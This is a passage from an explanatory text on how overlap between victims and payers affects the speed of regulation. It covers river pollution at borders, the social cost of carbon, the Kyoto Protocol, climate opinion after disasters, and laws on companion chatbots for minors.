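If officials neglect outsiders because outsiders cannot reward or punish them, a higher government should be able to change the officials' behavior by changing their rewards. Local leaders in China depend on their superiors for promotion, and in 2006, according to the American Economic Association, the central government gave them new incentives to keep rivers clean.

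Kahn, Li and Zhao (2015) found in *Water Pollution Progress at Borders* that the pollutants the central government had targeted fell at provincial boundaries, but heavy metals, which it had not targeted, did not. This makes it less likely that the rivers improved only because factories were closing or moving away, since heavy metals would probably have fallen too. An earlier version, *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* (2013), describes the method as a difference in differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period.

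Upstream officials responded because pollution at the border now affected their careers, but they had little reason to protect downstream residents from anything that nobody was measuring. Those residents lived no closer than before and still had no say over the officials.

The University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* describes a related study of water regulations that took effect in 2003. Local officials enforced the rules more heavily on firms that the central government tracked. Those firms became significantly less productive, while the others kept polluting.

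Borders can also limit where pollution goes. *Administrative Boundary Reforms and Firm Pollution in China* (2026) examines the areas around counties whose boundaries or administrative status changed. After these reforms, nitrogen oxide emissions rose significantly in neighboring counties within the same prefecture, the level of government above the county, but not in neighboring counties across the prefecture's border. We would expect the opposite if governments simply wanted their pollution to fall on outsiders. One possible explanation is that a prefecture can steer factories to another part of its own territory but not into another prefecture. The study tracks where firms pollute after a reform, not how officials treat smoke or water that crosses a border, so it doesn't contradict the other results.

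Negotiation between neighbors may also help. Brazil has set up river basin committees, where upstream and downstream counties can bargain with each other and with water users. In areas without a committee, Lipscomb and Mobarak found that pollution rose 2.1% for each kilometer closer to the border where a river leaves a county. In areas with one, the estimated rise was 0.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But only 23 stations were in areas with a working committee, and the difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant.

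Unlike neighbors, people who live a century apart cannot bargain in this way, as Gardiner argued. The border studies compare people alive at the same time, so they don't estimate how much weight officials give to future generations. They also measure only how much pollution officials tolerate, not how many years a government takes to act.

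## Climate change: how much of the damage falls on those who would pay

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever people release it, unlike sewage, which does most of its harm a short way downstream. No country can therefore steer the harm toward its neighbors or keep the climate benefit of a cut for itself. A country's share of the damage depends on its size, wealth and climate, and even for the largest countries it is far below half.

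### The damage from one more ton

The social cost of carbon is the estimated damage, in money, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. It includes lost harvests, illness and flooded property. A government calculates the climate benefit of a rule by multiplying this figure by the number of tons the rule prevents. At $50 a ton, a rule that prevents a million tons a year has a climate benefit of $50 million a year.

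Economists estimate the figure using models that combine the climate and the economy. Economists first project emissions, then calculate how much carbon dioxide will build up in the air, how much it will warm the planet and how much income will be lost as a result. They then run the model again with slightly higher emissions and discount the extra damage to the present. *Technical Support Document* (Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon, 2010), written by a dozen US agencies and White House offices, averaged the results of three such models. For a ton emitted in 2010, the damage came to $35 at a discount rate of 2.5%, $21 at 3% and $5 at 5%.

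These global figures count damage everywhere, while domestic figures count only damage within one country. American agencies had previously given more weight to domestic figures. In one fuel economy rule, for example, the Department of Transportation considered a domestic value of $2 a ton and a global value of $33.

The working group preferred the global figure because American emissions do damage around the world and the United States, which was asking other countries to cut theirs, could not solve the problem alone. For agencies that also wanted a domestic figure, it suggested taking 7% to 23% of the global one, which gives $1.50 to $4.90 if the global figure is $21. The low end came from one of the three models. The high end was the American share of the world economy, on the assumption that warming takes the same fraction of every country's income. The group called the range "highly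 speculative" and noted that the model behind the low end left out indirect harm to the United States through migration or political turmoil abroad.

A share measured in money is also a poor guide to who suffers most. EPA values a prevented death abroad in proportion to the country's income. *Seven Recommendations for Pricing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2023) defends this approach because poorer people can pay less to lower their risks. The working group considered giving more weight to a dollar lost by a poor person, but decided against it for domestic rules. If 14% of the damage is American, the other victims have a fifth of American incomes on average, and a dollar matters five times as much to them, this weighting would lower the American share to about 3%.

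### How the choice of figure decides whether a rule passes

For a single ton, the rule sB > C means that the payers' share of the damage times the social cost of carbon must exceed the cost of preventing that ton. If the payers are Americans as a whole, that product is the domestic social cost of carbon.

In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the working group and told agencies to follow the 2003 guidance, which focuses on domestic effects. *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, compares the estimates before and after the change. For a ton emitted in 2020, at the same 3% discount rate, the global figure was $50 and the new domestic one was $7, so s was 0.14. A rule that prevents emissions at $30 a ton therefore gives the world a net gain of $20 a ton but Americans a net loss of $23. Any rule that costs between $7 and $50 a ton is worthwhile by the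 global figure but not by the domestic one. The administration also had agencies report results at a 7% discount rate, which lowered the damage estimate further.

In 2018 the Bureau of Land Management withdrew most of a rule on methane, another greenhouse gas, that restricted the waste of gas from wells on public land. According to Resources for the Future's *Hazy Treatment of Health Benefits*, switching to a figure that counted only domestic climate damage was enough to make the repeal look worthwhile. The environmental law group Earthjustice said in its complaint against the repeal that the new figure cut the rule's projected benefits by at least 87%. A federal court found the use of the domestic figure arbitrary, according to Climate Case Chart's *California v. Bernhardt*. The court also wrote that economists had soundly rejected a purely domestic focus, but Resources for the Future's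 *The Trump Administration’s Regulatory Repeal Agenda Faces Another Setback* replies that economists still legitimately debate it.

Fraas and colleagues want agencies to report both the domestic and the global figure. They argue that American voters have a right to know what they would gain, and that the Clean Air Act is meant to benefit the nation. They accept that a global figure may encourage other countries to act. But they would count only the foreign cuts that a binding agreement requires, because most countries are missing their targets under the 2015 Paris Agreement.

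Counting only domestic climate benefits leaves out some of what the payers gain. Power plants that burn less coal also emit less sulfur dioxide and fewer fine particles, and much of the resulting health benefit stays in the country. If preventing a ton of carbon dioxide brings $50 in climate benefits, 14% of them domestic, and $30 in health benefits, all of them domestic, the payers receive 46% of the total. When EPA proposed in 2017 to repeal the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's limits on carbon from power plants, it left out climate benefits abroad. In several scenarios it also lowered the health benefits by assuming that some air pollutants do no harm below certain levels (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

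The Biden administration returned to counting global damage, and in 2023 EPA raised its central figure to $190, using newer damage estimates and a discount rate of about 2%. Fraas and colleagues note that lowering this rate from 2.5% to 1.5% raises the estimate from $120 to $340.

The second Trump administration told agencies to stop putting a money value on climate damage, rather than return to the domestic figure of 2017. Its May 2025 memo, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), tells agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a law plainly requires it, and then to consider only domestic effects unless the law demands more. It says that even agencies that must count emissions should not price the damage, because Clark considers the uncertainties too great, including those about the discount rate, future economic growth and whether human emissions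 are changing the climate at all. *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that EPA followed this policy a month later, when it proposed to repeal limits on carbon from power plants. EPA has since repealed them, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Cruel Disregard for People’s Health*.

If a regulator puts no value on climate damage, B is zero for the climate part of any rule, whatever s is. EPA's analysis of its 2026 repeal of vehicle standards left out both climate damage and local air pollution, and counted only the first two and a half years of drivers' fuel savings. It found that the repeal could make households and businesses up to $1 trillion better off over 25 years. Resources for the Future included climate damage, modeled the effect on car buyers directly, and found a loss to society of at least $700 billion through 2050.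 Officials have also claimed savings of $1.3 trillion, a figure that also covers trucks. *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’* (McDonald, 2026) reports that one of EPA's own calculations showed the repeal could cost billions.

Much of the benefit that EPA left out would have gone to Americans. Drivers would have spent less on fuel, as they spent less on repairs when lead came out of gasoline. Resources for the Future later analyzed the vehicle and power plant repeals together and estimated that the extra air pollution adds about $780 billion to the lost benefits. Concern for American interests alone therefore can't explain these repeals, unless officials doubted that the benefits were real.

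### What the Kyoto Protocol offered the United States

The Kyoto Protocol required rich countries to cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, but developing countries made no such commitment. Sunstein took the estimates below, in billions of 1990 dollars, from a 2000 book by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| | All parties comply | Only the United States complies |
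|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | 12 | 0 |
| Cost to the United States | 325 | 325 |
| Net benefit | −313 | −325 |

The worldwide benefit was $96 billion, of which Americans would have received 12.5%. Even if they had received all of it, they would still have paid more than three times as much as they gained. The main problem was that the total benefit was small. Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to lower the temperature in 2100 by just 0.03°C, because it left out China and India and required only modest cuts from the rich countries.

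The cost was very uncertain because it depended on how freely companies could buy permits from countries where cuts were cheap. It ranged from $91 billion with worldwide trading to $852 billion with none. At $91 billion, the cost to America would have been slightly below the world's benefit and far above America's own benefit. Whether one counts benefits abroad matters much only near the low end of that range.

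In July 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries. Several governments that accepted the treaty had to do little to comply. Russia only had to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they had already fallen to 70% of that. Germany's emissions had also fallen sharply without a climate policy, because East German industry had collapsed.

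Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, doubts that any such cost-benefit calculation explains American policy. He worked in the government from 1992 to 2001 and says that officials had no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis of Kyoto. When one of his staff asked President Bush why he would not sign, Bush replied that it "wouldn't be cool". Magraw blames a Congress hostile to regulation, the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry, powerful supporters of coal, and a Senate that had become unwilling to ratify environmental treaties.

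Sunstein's explanation requires only that politicians had a rough sense that Kyoto was a bad deal for the United States, and the Senate's unanimous vote is good evidence that they did. But the causes Magraw names could have produced the same vote. A senator from a coal state would have opposed the treaty even if the country as a whole had stood to gain.

Orszag and Dinan, in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, accept that countries weigh their own costs and benefits but think Sunstein's figures understate the benefits. Orszag was then director of the Congressional Budget Office and Dinan its climate adviser. The estimates treat catastrophe as a single probability of losing a quarter of the world's income, then divide the expected loss among countries in advance. This turns a small chance of an enormous loss into a certain, modest loss. Orszag and Dinan suggest thinking of emission cuts as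 insurance, which people buy even though they expect to pay in more than they get back.

They also doubt that anybody can divide the damage from a catastrophe among countries, because large enough damage in one region would spill over into the others. Magraw notes that a major shift in ocean currents would seriously harm every country. A domestic share of 7% or 14% may therefore be reasonable for gradual warming but much too low for the worst outcomes.

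### Which countries lose most

Orszag and Dinan reprint older estimates of what 2.5°C of warming would cost the largest emitters.

| | Share of world emissions in 2000 | Damage, as a share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.6% | 0.45% |
| China | 14.7% | 0.22% |
| European Union | 14.0% | 2.83% |
| Russia | 5.7% | −0.65% |
| India | 5.6% | 4.93% |

The two largest emitters had little to lose from climate change, and Russia would gain. India had the most to lose, but it was poor and emitted little. The European Union pushed for cuts. In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's terms, it was the only one of the five that was both vulnerable and rich enough to do so.

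*Country-level social cost of carbon* (Ricke, Drouet and colleagues, 2018) estimated the social cost of carbon separately for nearly every country. It used statistical studies of how economic growth has varied with temperature, and found a global cost of $417 a ton, far above the official figures of the time. India's loss was the largest, at $86 a ton, followed by $48 for the United States and $47 for Saudi Arabia. China and Brazil each lost $24. Canada, northern Europe and the former Soviet Union gained, because they are colder than the temperature at which economies seem to grow fastest.

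In these estimates the United States bears about 11% of the damage. That share is near the middle of the 2010 range, but the estimated total is now much larger, so the United States would gain enough from many emissions cuts to justify their cost. China's share is about 6%, so it has less reason than the United States to act alone, although it now emits far more.

The ranking is uncertain. The likely range for the United States was $1 to $118. The method also assumes that a warmer year can slow growth permanently, so small effects compound into very large ones by 2100. *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* (Nath, Ramey and Klenow, 2024) argues that growth can't stay slower indefinitely, because technology spreads between countries and keeps their growth rates from drifting apart. Its projected losses are two to four times smaller than those from permanent growth effects, but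 three to five times larger than if warming lowered income only once.

### If the damage is much larger

In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024) challenge the idea that climate policy requires countries to act against their own interest. They estimate that 1°C of global warming lowers world output by 12%, about six times as much as earlier work suggested, and put the social cost of carbon at $1,056 a ton.

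Earlier studies mostly compared countries to see whether a country's economy did worse in years when it was unusually warm. These comparisons leave out anything that affects all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig instead used about sixty years of data on the world's average temperature. They predicted each year's temperature from earlier years and treated the difference between the predicted and actual temperatures as a shock, caused by natural events such as El Niño and volcanic eruptions. They then tracked world output for ten years after each shock and found that it kept falling for several years after a warm one. They attribute the large effect to extreme heat, drought, storms and heavy rain, which are much more closely related to the temperature of the whole planet, including the oceans, than to that of any one country.

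They put the cost of many American climate policies at about $80 for each ton of emissions prevented. They calculate that, on conventional estimates, each ton emitted costs the United States $30, so it would lose money by acting alone. On their own estimates, each ton costs it $211, so it would gain $131 for each ton it prevented, even if no other country acted. In a 2025 paper, *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, they reach the same conclusion for the European Union.

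The table compares the estimates for the United States. They are for different years and not adjusted for inflation.

| Estimate | Global damage per ton | US damage per ton | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency Working Group, 2010 | $21 | $1.50 to $4.90 | 7% to 23% |
| Figures compared by GAO, 2020 | $50 | $7 | 14% |
| Ricke and colleagues, 2018 | $417 | $48 | 11% |
| Bilal and Känzig, 2024 | $1,056 | $211 | 20% |

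The global damage in the last row is fifty times that in the first, but the American share stays within the original range. If Bilal and Känzig are right, the United States should act because the total damage is so large, not because Americans bear more of it. With a 20% share, the United States gains from making a cut that costs $80 a ton on its own once global damage exceeds $400 a ton. EPA's estimate of $190 is too low to justify that cut, since even 23% of it is only $44.

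The reliability of the new estimate depends mostly on the data, which cover sixty years and contain only a few large global temperature shocks. Some of the biggest El Niño events, those of 1972–73, 1982–83 and 1997–98, also coincided with economic crises that had other causes, namely the first oil crisis, the Latin American debt crisis and the Asian financial crisis. Bilal and Känzig control for oil prices and other economic conditions, but with so few events it is hard to be sure that they have removed all the effects of these crises.

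They also have to extrapolate from brief shocks of a few tenths of a degree to lasting warming of several degrees. People may adapt to a permanent change in ways they would not for a single hot year, although lasting heat could also do damage that a short shock does not. Finally, Bilal and Känzig calculate from their estimate that income per person would now be 37% higher if the planet had not warmed since 1960. It would be surprising if economists had overlooked a loss that large, though a slow loss that affected every country would be hard to notice.

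Even if the estimate were more than double the true figure, a cut costing $80 would still benefit the United States by more than it costs. But that benefit would be spread over centuries, and most of the people who will receive it can't pay for the cut now.

### People alive today and later generations

Orszag and Dinan wrote in 2008 that the warming from a ton of carbon dioxide peaks about 40 years after the emission. Ricke and Caldeira later found, in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after a carbon dioxide emission* (2014), that most of the warming lasts for more than a century but that it peaks after about 10 years. People who pay to cut emissions can therefore live to see some of the benefit.

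A simple calculation gives a sense of how much. Suppose a ton does a steady amount of damage each year, apart from growing with the economy, and let δ be the discount rate minus that growth rate. Suppose also that the world's population stays constant and that people now alive die off evenly over the next 80 years. Their share of the total discounted damage is then

1 − (1 − e^(−80δ)) / (80δ).

The table gives the results, with the damage in the first year set at 1.

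| δ | Damage to people now alive | Damage to people born later | Share of people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 1% | 31 | 69 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 35 | 165 | 18% |

The estimated damage to people now alive changes little from row to row. A lower discount rate mainly raises the estimate of damage to people not yet born. So when governments argue about whether to use 2% or 3%, they are mostly arguing about how much to pay to protect later generations.

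If δ is 1%, Americans now alive would receive 31% of Bilal and Känzig's $211, or about $66 a ton. That is less than the $80 it costs to cut a ton. They would still come out ahead on cheaper cuts, but the full program would require some generosity toward later Americans. With EPA's $190 and a domestic share of 14%, living Americans would receive only about $8 a ton. Both amounts are probably too high, because each further degree of warming is likely to do more damage than the last, so more of the harm would come later.

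Most of the victims were also unborn in the ozone case, and people alive at the time received only 3% to 4% of the national benefit. Americans alive today would receive a similar fraction of the world's benefit from an American cut in carbon dioxide, about 4% if s is 0.14 and δ is 1%. But protecting the ozone layer cost around 1% of the national benefit or less, whereas an $80 cut in carbon dioxide costs 42% of the $190 benefit that EPA estimates. Distance in time can't explain why governments acted so much faster on ozone than on climate change, and the difference in cost explains it better.

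The average also hides large differences between people already alive. In *Global emergence of unprecedented lifetime exposure to climate extremes*, Grant and colleagues (2025) combined climate models with population data to estimate how many heatwaves, floods and other extremes each birth cohort will live through. They called a person's exposure unprecedented if fewer than one in 10,000 people would have experienced as much in a preindustrial climate.

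For heatwaves, 16% of people born in 1960 will pass that threshold, whatever happens to emissions. Among people born in 2020, 52% will pass it if warming is limited to 1.5°C by 2100, and 92% if it reaches 3.5°C. Emission cuts can therefore keep up to 40% of today's young children from passing it, but they don't change the share of people in their sixties who will. Poorer and more vulnerable groups face a higher risk.

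Some people exposed to climate change may escape harm, as when a family with air conditioning gets through a heatwave. Still, many of the people who would gain most from cutting emissions are already alive but too young to vote. Their parents and grandparents can vote and would have to pay, so whether emissions are cut depends partly on how much they care about what happens to these children late in this century.

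### Free riding or conflict at home

Most of these comparisons treat a country as one payer that weighs its gains against its costs. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that this approach has misled researchers. If free riding were the main obstacle, they reason, governments would make their emissions cuts depend on what others did, waiting for a treaty to bind their rivals and giving up when a large emitter left. Aklin and Mildenberger find little evidence of this. Governments adopted climate policies whether or not other countries did, and most members of the Kyoto Protocol stayed after the United States refused to join.

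They think conflict within countries explains more. Climate policy takes money from coal companies, oil producers and their workers, and creates opportunities for other firms. Whether a country acts depends on which side has more power. On this view, a government may reject a policy that would benefit the nation as a whole, or adopt one that would leave it worse off.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reply in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* that the predictions Aklin and Mildenberger tested do not follow from the theory of free riding. A free rider still makes the cuts that are worth their cost at home, and it has no general reason to stop when others do. The invented acid rain game between Britain and Sweden illustrates this. Without any agreement, Britain cuts 91 units. If Sweden then stopped cutting, Britain would cut 118, because with more acid in the air each further cut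 would be worth more to it. Both numbers are well below the 241 units Britain would cut if the two countries cooperated, so Britain is free riding in both cases, even though an observer would see it acting alone and ignoring Sweden's failure to cut.

The reply is right that policies adopted without a treaty don't show that free riding is unimportant, because they may still be much weaker than the policies countries would choose together. But it doesn't show that free riding is the main obstacle, and some governments have done more than their own gain would justify. Sunstein was puzzled that California limited its greenhouse gases in 2006, roughly along the lines of Kyoto. The state has about a seventh of the American economy, so if the United States bears 14% of the damage, California bears about 2%. If a ton of emissions does $50 of damage worldwide, California would gain about $1 from each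 ton it prevented.

The two explanations can both be true. The size of sB − C limits what a self-interested country would want to do, and domestic conflict determines how much of that it does. The history of the American social cost of carbon fits the domestic explanation better. The government used a global figure under Obama, a domestic one in Trump's first term, a much higher global one under Biden, and none after Trump returned. America's exposure to warming and the behavior of other countries changed far less abruptly than the party in power did.

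## Does support for climate policy rise when the harm comes close?

Overlap between victims and payers can speed up regulation only if the people harmed notice the harm, connect it with its cause and ask for rules. Researchers have tested this for climate change by running experiments that make the harm feel closer and by studying how people vote after a fire or flood near their homes.

Psychological distance is how remote a harm feels in time, place, likelihood and kind of victim. Someone in Ohio who thinks warming might flood Bangladesh in 2080 sees it as distant in all four ways. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed the research and found little evidence for many campaigners' assumption that this feeling keeps people from acting. In opinion polls, most people say climate change is happening now and nearby.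 People who see it as distant do not necessarily do less about it, and making it feel closer does not reliably lead them to do more.

Even so, a large minority sees climate change as remote. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which about 40% of Americans report little or no impact on their communities and do not expect much in the next 30 years. But if most people already feel that the harm is close, remoteness can explain only part of the delay in climate policy.

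### Making the harm feel near

Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one, participants read about two recent disasters in their own region, which for Americans were the 2021 heat wave and hurricanes Harvey and Irma. They then described how climate change would affect them, their family and friends, and their community. Another group thought of a child under five and wrote a letter for that child to read in about 2055, describing what they had done to leave a healthy planet. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

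On a 100-point scale, the nearness exercise raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points, more than any other exercise. The letter raised support for climate policy the most, by 2.6 points. Both effects are small, partly because average belief was already about 86 and average policy support about 72.

The nearness exercise raised belief even among skeptics but did little to increase their support for climate policies. The letter raised support at nearly every level of initial belief. Some of the policies, such as higher taxes on fuel and meat, would visibly cost participants money, but others, such as protecting forests, would not. Participants answered within minutes of finishing the exercise, so we don't know how long either effect lasts.

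Neither exercise made people work harder for the climate. Participants could have up to eight real trees planted by searching pages of numbers for certain combinations, one page per tree. Those who did the nearness exercise or wrote the letter planted fewer trees than the control group. Both exercises took a long time, which may have used up people's patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the other exercises seemed to increase tree planting, but these two still did not. Thinking hard about a huge problem may also make planting a few trees seem futile.

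Researchers disagree about why the letter works. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* (2025) argues that the letter makes future people feel closer, and so treats the 63-country experiment as evidence that psychological distance still matters. Sinclair and colleagues had tested this more directly by trying 17 exercises on 7,624 Americans and measuring how distant climate change felt afterward. The letter made people more willing to act and to share information, but neither it nor the other exercises about the future made climate change feel closer. The letter did increase people's anger, hope and determination, and their confidence that they could do something.

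Personal stakes did matter in the American experiment. People who imagined themselves in a future damaged by climate change became more willing to act than those who imagined a fictional character there. This exercise had the strongest effect on willingness to act, but the letter, which was about protecting somebody else, had nearly as strong an effect.

### Votes after fires and floods

Votes on expensive measures are a better test of support than stated intentions, which commit people to nothing. Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) used the timing of Californian wildfires to study votes on such measures. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 km of a recent fire, but the effect was close to zero beyond 15 km. It was also close to zero in Republican areas, even near a fire.

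Swiss voters decide on national policies several times a year, so researchers can see how long such an effect lasts. In *Do natural disasters help the environment?*, Baccini and Leemann (2020) studied eight votes on climate-related measures between 1998 and 2009 in more than 2,800 municipalities. They compared places that had suffered a damaging flood or landslide in the previous twelve months with places that had similar risk, terrain, rainfall and party support. The affected places voted 2.3 percentage points more in favor, when average support was 42%. Following the same municipalities from vote to vote gave a smaller effect of 0.9 to 1.3 points.

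Baccini and Leemann also checked whether these places simply had greener voters. Floods that came after a vote were unrelated to its result, and floods before a vote did not affect referendums about the European Union. This suggests that the floods themselves changed the votes on climate measures.

The effect was about 9 points immediately after a flood. It shrank by roughly a point a month and was undetectable after ten months. Baccini and Leemann mention similar evidence from the United States, where unusually warm weather briefly strengthened belief in global warming.

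A flood barely changes what a voter would gain from climate policy, because the measure on the ballot would prevent about as much future damage if it passed the month before the flood as the month after. The voters probably responded because the flood made them think about the danger, and many later stopped thinking about it.

In *Ten Years of Extreme Weather Events and Their Influence on Climate Beliefs*, Ghasemi, Malavasi and colleagues (2025) found a more lasting pattern in Australia. Between 2013 and 2022, belief in climate change was stronger and the Green vote was higher in postcodes with more long-term exposure to disasters. Repeated disasters may keep climate change in people's minds longer than a single flood does.

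### Connecting the disaster with climate change

In Switzerland, floods had more effect where more people had a university degree or similar qualification, though this result was only marginally significant. Where hardly anybody had one, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. Baccini and Leemann used education as a rough measure of whether people knew that climate change can make floods more likely. Both their result and the Californian one could arise because disasters influence people who already connect them with climate change.

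*Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. Exposure to most kinds of extreme weather did not predict support for climate policy. People who blamed extreme weather on climate change were more supportive, whether or not they had been exposed to it. But this is a correlation, and people who already favor climate policy may be more likely to blame climate change for extreme weather.

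In the United States, the link between seeing climate harm and accepting its cause can be weak. According to the National Observer (2024), extreme weather became more noticeable to the most conservative voters over seven years, yet the share of conservative Republicans who said global warming wasn't happening rose from 27% to 37%.

Even people who blame climate change for a disaster may want something other than lower emissions. Hilbig and Riaz (2021), in *Natural Disasters and Green Party Support*, used about 600,000 survey responses to study the severe flood in Germany shortly before the 2021 federal election. People in flooded areas showed little or no extra concern about climate change or support for the Greens. One reason was that they wanted disaster relief more than climate policy. Another was that the flood affected opinion across the whole country, and comparing flooded areas with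 dry ones cannot detect a change that happened in both.

Arin, Devereux and colleagues studied the same flood in *Flooding the vote*, using individual voters' histories, and reached a different result. Flooding made people who had not voted Green before 4 to 5 points more likely to do so, but it reduced Green voting among people who had. These effects could offset each other in local totals, but probably not completely. If one voter in ten had previously voted Green, support among those voters would have had to drop by about 40 points to cancel out the gain among everyone else. The two studies therefore seem to disagree about the size of the effect as well as about who changed their vote.

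Bocconi University's *Vaia and the Ballot Box* reports Simone Cremaschi and Piero Stanig's finding that the storm Vaia in Italy increased support for the Lega, a party that was skeptical about climate change, because voters rewarded the government's handling of the emergency. Harm close to home did affect how these people voted, but they judged politicians on the emergency response, which helped them much sooner than any emission cut could.

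### What people would pay, and for whom

Local harm also matters a lot to people when they choose between sources of energy. In *Cheap and Clean*, Ansolabehere and Konisky (2014) describe Americans' main concerns about energy as more local than global. Konisky told the MIT Energy Initiative that local damage to health and the environment moved people significantly more than global effects did. According to a passage from the book quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists, most Americans would not pay more than a few extra dollars a month for electricity, even if that "solved global warming".

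This supports the overlap explanation and suggests that people may accept a limit on carbon to get cleaner air near power plants. A government that leaves those local health benefits out of its analysis, as EPA now does, hides the gains voters seem to care about most.

Other surveys suggest that people are much more generous. Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, and 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, according to Carbon Brief. Another 6% would give a smaller amount, and 26% would give nothing.

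The share of people willing to give 1% of their income was somewhat higher where warming is more dangerous. It averaged 77% in the hottest fifth of countries and 64% in the coldest fifth, and 78% in the poorest fifth compared with 62% in the richest. We would expect this if people care more about harm to themselves. But interviewers usually visited people in poor countries and telephoned them in rich ones, and it may be harder to say no to someone at the door. One percent of income is also a much smaller sum in a poor country.

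The differences between countries are small compared with the overall willingness to pay, and that willingness is hard to explain by self-interest. A household earning $60,000 a year would give $600. At $80 a ton, that would prevent 7.5 tons of emissions, a benefit to the world of about $1,400 at EPA's social cost of carbon of $190 a ton. The household would receive far less than one cent of that. Anyone who would really make this payment is either helping other people or doing a fair share of a common effort.

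The second motive seems important, since people were more willing to give if they thought many of their compatriots would. But on average they guessed that only 43% were willing. This underestimate could hold back climate policy even where most people would accept the cost, because people wrongly expect to be in the minority. Correcting it might help, but when Vlasceanu and colleagues told participants how many people shared their concern, neither belief in climate change nor support for policy rose.

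Saying yes to a survey is easier than paying every month. In an American sample, people who said they would give 1% of their income donated 43% more to a climate charity than those who said they would not. The answers are therefore some evidence of willingness to pay, but they don't show that 69% of people would pay. Americans would also add only a few dollars a month to their electricity bills, far less than the $50 a month that a household earning $60,000 would owe at 1% of income. People may think differently about a percentage than about a bill, or about a contribution to a shared effort than about a higher price.

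The economist Adrien Fabre told Drilled, a climate news outlet, that most people in high-income countries support global redistribution to poorer ones, even when they understand that they would have to pay for it.

### From opinion to rules

Overall, the studies find only a weak link between personal experience and opinion. A meta-analysis of 302 studies found a correlation of about 0.1 between experiencing climate change and being aware of it, so experience accounts for only about 1% of the variation in awareness. Peter Howe, who worked on the meta-analysis, describes the effects on opinion as limited and inconsistent, according to the Niskanen Center's *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change*. The same page reports Sam Rowan's finding that neither temperature shocks nor natural disasters seem to produce climate reforms at any level of government.

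Harm close to home therefore reliably gets people's attention, sometimes strengthens their belief and can shift a vote by several points, but there is little sign that it changes regulation. One reason may be that the effect fades before a law can pass. The Swiss effect disappeared within ten months, whereas Congress took ten years to pass a law on acid rain. A flood would make much difference only if it came shortly before a vote, in a place where people already blame climate change.

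Harm close to home has produced quick rules in other cases. American cities banned leaded gasoline soon after the workers' deaths in 1924, and consumers gave up aerosols before anyone had measured ozone loss. A city could reduce the lead its residents breathed by keeping leaded fuel out of its filling stations, but a flooded town that cuts its carbon emissions will flood just as often. Its residents can protect themselves much better by demanding a higher dike, and most of the people who would benefit from lower emissions live elsewhere.

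## Present AI harms: children, households and workers

Some of the harm that AI does today is as local as lead from car exhaust. Some teenagers have become dependent on chatbots, and some families have ended up living beside data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Their governments could protect them, and they or their parents can vote. If regulation comes faster when victims and payers overlap, we would expect governments to have dealt with these harms sooner than with AI catastrophes that have not happened.

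The question is harder to test for AI than for the environmental cases. There are no official figures on costs and benefits like those the EPA produced for lead and ozone, so we have to judge a rule's cost by what it requires and how companies react to it. It is also debatable when to start measuring how long regulation took, and the comparisons below mostly start from the first case that got national attention.

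### Children

A companion chatbot is an AI program that acts as a friend or partner, sometimes for months. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that the company lacked adequate safeguards even though he had repeatedly expressed suicidal thoughts. Less than a year later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots.

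The law took effect in January 2026. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), companies must tell users that the chatbot is not human and have a procedure for mental health crises. For minors, they must also block sexual content and provide regular breaks. Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026) reports that Google and Character.AI agreed that month to settle the Florida lawsuit and another by the family of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado, on terms that remain sealed.

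The companies pay for these safeguards, and they may earn less if teenagers spend less time chatting. Adults who use chatbots put up with some extra notices, but many of them are parents, so the safeguards often protect children in their own homes. A parent can also protect a child without a law by taking the phone away, which was not an option with leaded exhaust. Newsom argues for child safety laws on the grounds that parents "can't compete" with the companies' engineers.

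On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that this could amount to a complete ban for minors. Both bills were written to protect the same children, so overlap between those harmed and those who pay for regulation can't explain why he signed one and vetoed the other.

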